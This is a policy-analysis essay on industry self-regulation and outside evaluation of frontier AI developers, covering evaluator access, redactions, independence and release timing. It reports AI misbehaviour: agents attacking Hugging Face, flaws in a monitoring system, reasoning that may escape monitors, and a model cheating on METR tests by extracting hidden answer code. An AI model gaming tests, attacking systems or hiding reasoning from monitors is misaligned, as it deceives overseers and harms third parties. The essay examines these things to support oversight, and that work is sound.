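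One study examined 117 announcements by listed US companies between 1993 and 2008: 74 companies joining Climate Leaders, 23 setting a target and 20 joining Ceres. It excluded another 78 announcements because the company had released other important news at about the same time. For each of the 117, the study calculated the abnormal return, which is the part of the share's price change that the movement of the whole market does not explain.

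Jacobs, Singhal and Subramanian (2010) collected 780 announcements about environmental performance from the business press between 2004 and 2006 for *An empirical investigation of environmental performance and the market value of the firm*. Of these, 417 were companies' own initiatives and 363 were awards or certifications from outsiders. The sample included certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. An outside auditor checks that the company has a working system for managing its environmental effects, but the standard sets no limit on how much the company may pollute.

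The three-day returns in the table come from Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn and exclude autumn 2008, when the financial crisis made share prices extremely volatile. The two-day returns come from Jacobs and colleagues, as reported in Georgia Tech's *Study: Corporate Environmentalism Can Both Help, Hurt Stock Performance* (2010).

| What the company announced | Average abnormal return | Period |
|---|---|---|
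| Joining Climate Leaders | −1.00% | 3 days |
| Setting a greenhouse gas target | −1.13% | 3 days |
| Endorsing the Ceres principles | +0.45% (not statistically significant) | 3 days |
| A voluntary emission cut | −0.95% | 2 days |
| ISO 14001 certification | +0.77% | 2 days |
| A gift to an environmental cause | +0.46% | 2 days |

Investors lowered their valuations of companies that promised to emit less, but not of companies that passed an outside audit of their management. If they saw AI pledges the same way, they would dislike a promise to slow development and be indifferent to, or mildly pleased by, a promise to admit evaluators. Jacobs and colleagues offer another explanation for part of the pattern: investors prefer achievements to intentions. A certificate shows that the company has already done something. By that reasoning, investors should respond better to an AI developer's completed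 evaluation than to the pledge that preceded it.

The losses were large in dollars because the companies were large. The 58 that joined Climate Leaders outside the crisis months lost an average of $3 billion each in market value, and 39 of them had negative abnormal returns. But the result is sensitive to a small number of cases. When Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn included the autumn of 2008, the average abnormal return for all types of announcement shrank from −0.73% to −0.20%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that companies joining Ceres lost value too, so the contrast between a costly target and a vague principle rests partly on a result that changed between drafts.

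The evidence on certification is also mixed. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn cite work by Cañón-de-Francia and Garcés-Ayerbe, who found that ISO 14001 certification lowered the share prices of firms that polluted less and did less business abroad. Those firms had less to gain from a certificate but still had to pay for it.

Two other results from Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn bear on AI developers. Share prices fell further at companies with a high market value relative to book value, which usually means investors expect fast growth. Perhaps investors thought a growing company would struggle to meet its target, or was taking money from better projects. Share prices also fell further at companies whose rules gave shareholders less power over managers, and these companies were more likely to join. Their shareholders might reasonably have wondered whether the managers had joined for the company's benefit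 or their own.

Joining Climate Leaders had no measurable effect on rivals' share prices. Those prices should have risen if investors had expected the company that joined to lose customers to its rivals. After a company set a specific target, 13 of the 15 portfolios of rivals' shares had negative abnormal returns. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn suggest that investors took a specific target as a sign that regulation of the whole industry was becoming more likely.

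Jacobs (2014) studied voluntary emission cuts announced from 1990 to 2009 and found that the market's reaction became significantly less favourable over that period. So the response to AI pledges in one year may be a poor guide to the response a few years later.

### Whether volunteers behaved better

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its main US trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as planning for emergencies and finding ways to reduce waste.

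The codes did not say how much a company had to reduce its pollution. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used mandatory reports of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, they weighted each release by its toxicity. They then estimated the normal releases for a plant of each size and branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that amount.

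Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. A firm with a bad record has more to gain from a respectable label, which can help it in court after an accident and make it harder for critics to tell it apart from cleaner companies. Members also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. The yearly gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' annual changes. But non-members sped up much more after 1990, cutting their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, compared with less than 2 points for members.

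The evidence does not establish that Responsible Care made its members worse. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though that test has little power because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, or made the easy reductions before the programme started. King and Lenox suggest that the programme might even have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. But they found no sign that membership made firms improve faster.

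In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that the association first resisted the study's conclusions but later added outside verification to the programme, along with a system for disciplining members that fell short. His later research suggests that members became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. The article gives no figures for the improvement, and King is judging reforms that his own study helped bring about.

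King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute inspects its members' plants and is backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice showed the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Power companies also had less to lose by cooperating, because regulation protected them from much of the competition that chemical makers faced.

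September's White House Accord on AI at least includes an outside auditor, but like the original Responsible Care program, it gives nobody the power to expel or fine a signatory that ignores the auditor's findings.

### A shared reputation

An accident at one chemical company can lower the share prices of others, if investors take it as a sign that the whole industry is dangerous or expect new laws. Barnett and King studied this spillover in the US chemical industry in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. They found that accidents hurt other firms' share prices more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry began Responsible Care, its self-regulation program.

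The finding suggests that a voluntary programme can be valuable to companies even if it does little to improve their conduct, because for several years Responsible Care's members improved no faster than non-members. Investors may have been reassured without good reason, or they may have thought, correctly, that the programme made harsh legislation less likely. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and new rules on preventing accidents could have calmed investors even without the programme.

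*The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data from the chemical industry to test why companies took part in self-regulation. The results better fit the idea that companies joined to sustain a programme that helped the whole industry than the idea that they joined for a reward only members received. King and Lenox found that large companies, well-known brands and firms that specialised in chemicals were more likely to be members, which is consistent with this explanation. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so they had reason to act even if smaller competitors benefited without contributing.

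Frontier AI developers have a similar problem. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, customers and politicians had reason to ask whether other companies' agents might do the same. If a testing pledge by Anthropic makes AI in general seem safer, Google and xAI gain some of the trust it creates.

### Who pays the inspector

The best evidence on outside inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the customer.

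*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement at 473 factories, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. They picked about half of the factories at random and left the rest under the old system. They randomly assigned auditors to the chosen half and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

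Under the old system, auditors filed many false reports, typically putting pollution just below the legal limit. For particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys, they reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest at the factories that did not choose or pay them, so the difference was due to the incentives and not just to the people.

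Factories under the new system then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a moderate effect, and the worst polluters made the biggest cuts. They presumably expected the regulator to act on an honest report, since it could order a factory to close.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. An AI company that adopted only one of them might not get the whole benefit. The audits were also compulsory, so a factory that disliked its new auditor could not withdraw, whereas a developer that has volunteered can end the contract.

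Under its arrangement with Accenture, Anthropic picks the evaluator and pays it directly, much as factories did with their auditors under the old system in Gujarat. Accenture will not necessarily file false reports, since it has a worldwide reputation to protect and earns most of its money elsewhere, whereas a small auditing firm in Gujarat might depend on a few dozen factories. But the trial is a good reason to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator and to have a second team repeat some of the tests.

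### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluation to the work of resident bank examiners. These government supervisors work year-round with the largest American banks, often from offices inside them. They read internal reports, meet managers and question the banks' estimates of their own risks.

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser studied whether such close attention holds a bank back. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises through regional districts, and the biggest banks in a district get more of the supervisors' time than similar banks in districts with larger neighbours. The researchers matched these two groups and found that the banks that received more attention held safer loans and had steadier results, and did not grow more slowly or earn less.

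This is encouraging for Anthropic's case because it suggests that a company can have outsiders on site without losing much. However, every bank in the comparison already had supervisors of some kind, so the study measures only the effect of added scrutiny. It does not show what a developer would lose by admitting evaluators while its rivals admit none.

Bank examiners differ most from Anthropic's evaluators in their power. A bank cannot choose its examiners, limit what they read or send them home. If they find something dangerous, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation and have none of these powers. National banks do pay for their supervision, but the government sets the fees mainly by the bank's size, so a bank cannot use them to reward a lenient examiner.

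Banks also have protections that AI developers lack. An examiner who reveals what is in a bank's examination report can go to prison, which makes leaks to competitors less likely. An AI evaluator who leaks a training method has usually broken a contract, and the developer may have to sue after the secret is out. Banks also get benefits in return for being examined, including government deposit insurance, which is a large part of why people trust a bank whose examination reports they will never see. Since no government insures the users of an AI model, the developer has to earn their trust through what its evaluators publish.

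Even examiners with legal powers can fail to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not pushed the bank hard enough to correct them. Evaluators at an AI company could see just as much, but could press for changes only through persuasion and publicity.

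### Which findings could carry over to AI

The Gujarat result is the most likely to apply to AI, because it depends on a conflict of interest that is not specific to polluting industries. The finding that Responsible Care's members were dirtier than other firms is also relevant, because it fits signalling theory's prediction that careless companies will also sign a pledge that demands little of them.

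Investors' reactions are harder to apply to AI developers. It would be a mistake to assume that a testing pledge would lower a developer's value by the same 1%, which would be $15 billion for a $1.5 trillion company. The companies that lost value had promised to reduce emissions, which could mean rebuilding parts of their factories. A pledge to delay training is a better match, but a manufacturer can plan its cuts over seven years, whereas an AI developer that postpones a model by six weeks may lose its lead.

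The pace at which products change also explains why none of these studies measures what a firm loses by waiting for a test. A chemical plant may sell much the same product for decades, and it keeps selling that product during an inspection. So the programmes offer evidence about trust, conduct and the behaviour of inspectors, but almost none about D, the loss from delay, which could be the largest loss for an AI company.

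Researchers could detect when Responsible Care's members fell short because the law made every plant report the same chemicals in pounds. Without such a law, they would have had to rely on what volunteers chose to disclose, and Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite evidence that companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts were biased in their own favour. There is no agreed unit for measuring the danger of AI. Two competent evaluators can test the same model and reach different conclusions, and the model may be out of date before they resolve the disagreement. Repeat measurements like those used in Gujarat are possible for some AI tests, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer system, but are much harder when judging whether a company's safety culture is sound.

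The programmes with the best results also operated under existing or expected regulation. The nuclear institute could turn to a regulator, Gujarat's factories feared one, and the companies in 33/50 hoped to be ready for future rules. Responsible Care began as an attempt to avoid new regulation, and no regulator enforced its codes. If AI pledges work in the same way, developers that are confident of avoiding legislation will have less reason to keep their promises once outside evaluation becomes inconvenient.

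## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see and publish

There is no agreed standard, so each AI developer negotiates with each evaluator over what the evaluator can see, must keep secret and can publish. These terms largely determine how much a testing pledge exposes the developer and how much the public learns from it. The table compares five arrangements. Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and Faculty is Accenture's specialist AI business.

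| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | Who paid | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, October 2025 to May 2026 | Internal drafts and answers to written questions | METR | Their own review, noting where it relied on non-public evidence |
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence about risk | METR | Their own report, but non-public evidence only with the company's approval |
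| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | METR took no fee | A broad summary, with redactions they could not independently disclose |
| Faculty at Anthropic, from September 2026 | Still under discussion in October | Anthropic and Accenture | Still under discussion in October |
| METR's team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | METR | Their own findings, with narrow redactions they can dispute in public |

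### Access before the September pledges

The US AI Safety Institute needed OpenAI's consent, though not its money, to test the company's models before release, because the early access described in The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* was voluntary.

METR has seen more of what happens inside the companies. In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause particular kinds of serious harm, and METR publishes reviews of these reports. For the October 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and an unredacted draft critique by one of its own teams, answered written questions, and let METR interview key employees. In March 2026, METR reviewed another report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6.

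In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about specific passages and did not ask METR to comment on any particular redactions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But the assessment relied substantially on internal evidence, including Anthropic's private tests of how well models do AI research. So readers may have to take much of a report's evidence on trust even when nothing in it is redacted. METR's review helps because someone outside Anthropic has at least looked at some of that evidence.

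The pilot with four developers is the best evidence of what Google will accept. METR tested internal models and could read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. METR explained when it released the results that the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything else important to the conclusions.

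An evaluator who has read a redacted passage can tell readers whether it matters, which makes the redactions easier to interpret. Readers still have to trust the evaluator, but they no longer have to guess the developer's motives.

OpenAI was more guarded when it let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigate the Hugging Face attack. It first gave them two days on site, which grew to six over three visits. There was so much material to read in that time that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

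That summer METR and Redwood also sent one researcher each to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, using OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a summary. Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed account of the system's weak points would help attackers. Preventing the evaluators from disclosing that OpenAI had made redactions is harder to justify, since an attacker learns very little from a note that a passage is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time.

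### The argument over who controls the reports

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October both companies were in private talks seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for a story in The Indian Express.

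One proposed safeguard against leaks was for the developer's employees to watch the evaluators as they worked, but an employee is less likely to admit that a team cut corners if a colleague is listening. Another would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals, but if it covered whole organisations, METR could not work at Anthropic and OpenAI at once, and few other groups have its experience.

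Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

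Neither reply contradicts much of the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval over some evaluators' reports. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a right to remove confidential information can give a developer nearly as much control if the developer decides what is confidential. OpenAI's description of its standard practice also does not match the terms of its summer pilot, under which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

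Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely use such clauses, which do little harm when a supplier is installing a payroll system but could stop an evaluator from publishing its main finding.

Anthropic began to change its position within days. By 8 October its talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, and a person familiar with the talks later described the company as more open. Reuters published its story the following week, so the article did not cause the change, although reporters' questions might have contributed.

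### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

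CNA reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly if it does not reveal the redacted material. METR said its report would also describe the limits of its access.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
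2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
3. Evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish.

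A company has good reason to check that an evaluator can keep secrets before showing it everything. But Anthropic can block a first-tier evaluator's report and also decides whether that evaluator moves up, so an evaluator hoping for better access might soften its criticism without being asked. Publishing the criteria for promotion would reduce this pressure, particularly if they concerned security and competence rather than the evaluator's findings.

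METR has since published two reviews of sections of the August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November in METR's *Updates*. The later one appears to be the study described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. That study was heavily redacted and suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

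Even a right to make narrow redactions evidently lets a developer remove a lot of text. But Anthropic's control over confidential details did not stop METR from publishing a conclusion that alarmed many people and, according to NPR, increased concern about AI systems that build their successors. Both reviews concern a document that Anthropic wrote, however, so they are only a partial test of what METR can publish about problems it finds itself.

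### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI's November programme covers specific questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, evaluators can see unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. The terms differ between the four organisations.

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors, and will publish two reports.
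- **METR** will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.
- **Transluce** is reviewing OpenAI's own tests of alignment, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.
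- **Goodfire** studies what happens inside a model's network. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work publicly as an essential part of the deal.

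What Apollo learns in conversation is harder to publish. Mowshowitz quotes a condition that Apollo cannot use information from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that her team skipped a safety check. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and that the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

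The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer can be mistaken and publishing a rumour could do unfair damage. But many problems inside a company leave no record. The engineer's employer may also find out what she said, and perhaps who said it, when Apollo asks for confirmation.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four outside organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

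Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in how freely evaluators can talk to their staff. Both keep some technical secrets from evaluators, but Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, whereas OpenAI controls whom Apollo can talk to and what it can do with the answers. An evaluator at OpenAI is therefore less likely to hear about a problem it did not already know to look for.

### Why evidence of risk can also be a trade secret

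Some facts are valuable to a rival for the same reason that they matter to an evaluator. Today's leading models usually solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning, and developers read this text to see whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI used such text to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. A new design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out might make the model more capable, but would leave less of that reasoning for anyone to read.

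On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique of this kind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Whether or not the report was right about Astra, an evaluator would want to know about such a technique because it determines how much of the model's reasoning humans can check, but a competitor would want the same information in order to copy it. Apollo is assessing claims at OpenAI, including one that any reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable, which is hard to judge without knowing where the reasoning happens.

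Evaluators can partly assess how well a model can be monitored without seeing its design. They can stop it from writing out any reasoning and measure how difficult a problem it can still solve. If it can plan a complicated attack that way, reading its written reasoning offers little protection, whatever its architecture. A rival would learn much less from this test than from a diagram of the architecture. But the test covers only the current model, and evaluators who cannot see architectures will not know whether the next model will be harder to monitor until the company has built it.

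The speed of a developer's research presents a similar conflict. If AI is doubling the pace of progress inside a company, the public has reason to worry about losing control of the process, but details of how the company did it could also help competitors. METR could publish its estimate for Anthropic, but sceptical readers cannot check it without the missing evidence.

### Have evaluators leaked secrets to rivals?

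Reuters reported that developers fear leaks but gave no example of an evaluator taking a secret to a rival. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, is the fullest account of the dispute over leaks at OpenAI, and it gives no example either. This is only mildly reassuring, because employee-like access is new and a company that received a stolen training method would have strong reason to hide it.

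A small team of evaluators may add only a modest risk of leaks. If a thousand employees at a developer know important secrets and each evaluator is as likely to leak as each employee, adding six evaluators raises the chance of a leak by about 0.6%. Anthropic's evaluators cannot see model architecture, which should limit the damage from a leak. But an evaluation organisation may hold information from several competitors, so a single leak could hurt all of them.

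Secrets can also be stolen. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a digital key to models that were already public, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident. An organisation that knows the secrets of four leading developers is an obvious target. This makes OpenAI's insistence on its own devices easier to defend than its restrictions on conversation, because keeping files on the developer's premises protects them from thieves without removing anything from the report.

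### The dismissals at OpenAI

The most serious public accusation concerns three OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, whom the company fired around the end of September. The claim that they were fired over contact with evaluators has two origins. One is the first report, in the Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Citing people familiar with the matter, the report said that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* points out that the report did not link the dismissals to METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

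The link to METR comes from the researchers themselves. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, wrote on X on 8 October that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Both men deny sharing company secrets. Wang said she was dismissed for opening an executive's email, so the claim about evaluators fits her case less well. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports these accounts.

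OpenAI told CBS News that three researchers it had fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). In a 9 October statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company added that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It did not specify the breach.

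According to a later Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI had been looking for the source of The Information's story about Astra. Balesni said OpenAI's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' private messages to him. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation. He denies leaking anything confidential to The Information. OpenAI said using the messaging app Signal was against its rules but was not the only reason for the dismissals.

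Contact with an outside evaluator probably played a part. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was among its complaints. Nobody has shown publicly that the researchers disclosed a secret, or that OpenAI used the accusation as a pretext. Even if OpenAI's worst suspicion were true, the secret would have gone to a news outlet, where competitors could learn of it, rather than directly to a competitor.

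The dismissals could make evaluation harder in either case. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to set clear rules for how staff deal with auditors. OpenAI's November terms are clearer, but they require evaluators to tell the company about any unapproved approach, which may not reassure an employee who was already nervous.

### How independent the evaluators are

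Critics have raised concerns about payment, personal ties and the developer's power to choose its evaluator. Faculty is the clearest example of the concern about payment. CNA reported in September that Anthropic and Accenture had each committed at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Anthropic defends paying Accenture directly by saying the work is urgent. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, agreed that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

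Under the researchers' letter of 18 September, evaluators could take developers' money if the amount did not depend on the findings and no frontier developer owned or controlled the evaluator. Faculty could meet the payment condition by charging a fixed fee, but a client could still choose another evaluator when the contract ends. The letter's ban on other significant business with a developer may be harder to meet for a consultancy as large as Accenture, which sells services to big companies of every kind.

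Goodfire has a similar difficulty. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that might still sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, because helping engineers find faults does not require the independence that reporting on them to the public does.

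METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units in which they charge for using a model), according to METR's *Featured Research*. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times.

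That deals with the companies' money but not with friendships or with funding from people who have invested in Anthropic. Such ties do not prove bias, and METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic did not favour the company. They are also hard to avoid because the field is small, and the people best able to evaluate frontier models often know the people who build them. Disclosing the ties helps, as does using several evaluators with different backers.

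Every evaluator depends on the developer for access, however it is funded. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood said OpenAI's feedback led them to change the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But if even an unpaid evaluator considers whether it or others will be invited back, paying evaluators from a common fund would solve only part of the problem.

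### Proposed standards

OpenAI proposed in September that developers and assessors agree on scope and access before testing begins, and that assessors disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their own findings. Developers could still protect sensitive information. METR went further in its proposal of 14 October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. METR thought evaluators experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The September letter, which had more than 200 signatures by mid-October, also asked for protection against retaliation.

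OpenAI and METR agree that evaluators should reach their own conclusions. They agree less about conversations with staff, and OpenAI's November terms for Apollo offer much less than METR asked for. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who decides whether information is sensitive enough to remove.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes dispute-resolution procedures, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before taking a job that creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic lets METR object publicly to a redaction. But when METR says a missing paragraph matters and Anthropic says it is a trade secret, readers can't tell who is right. Someone both sides trust who works for neither could read the paragraph and decide.

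## Whether outside testing has delayed releases

No frontier developer is known to have held back a model because outside evaluators had not finished testing it. This is only limited evidence that testing doesn't delay releases, since developers seldom publish the date an evaluator first got access. Most of the available dates are for releases and evaluators' reports. The table lists these for models that METR or the UK's AI Security Institute examined in 2025 and 2026. Most of the report dates come from the list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

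| Model | Released | Evaluator's report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | METR, 4 April 2025 | 39 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR, same day | None |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | METR, same day | None |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR, same day | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR, same day | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | METR, 12 March 2026 | Some weeks |
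| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026, to selected partners | METR, same day | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, 28 September 2026 | 25 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | METR, same day | None |

When an evaluator's report comes out on launch day, the evaluator and the developer have evidently agreed on a timetable, but the date does not show which of them waited for the other. The developer clearly did not hold the launch for a report published weeks later, though it may have seen the results before the launch.

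The testing period is clearest for Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had access for 10 business days through an API, a connection that lets outside software send requests to a model. The model was released on 22 September, so testing must have started by about 8 September. It probably started earlier, because Anthropic reviewed and edited METR's summary after the testing. The testing did not necessarily delay the release by ten days, since Anthropic also had to finish its own tests and write the system card, the document on a model's abilities and risks that developers publish at launch.

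Measuring the delay properly would require an identical model that no outsider had tested, and none exists. Comparing developers helps little, because the evaluations that METR lists as partnerships cover only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) describes a week in November 2025 when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each took the lead in turn, on the 18th, 19th and 24th. In a week like that, a delay of a few days could decide which company has the best model on sale. OpenAI still launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR had tested, one day after Google launched Gemini 3 Pro.

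### Short tests and the power to delay

A short test could mean that the evaluators worked efficiently, or that they could not ask for more time. GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful case because its test went badly. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that it completes half the time. The model kept cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last figure. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

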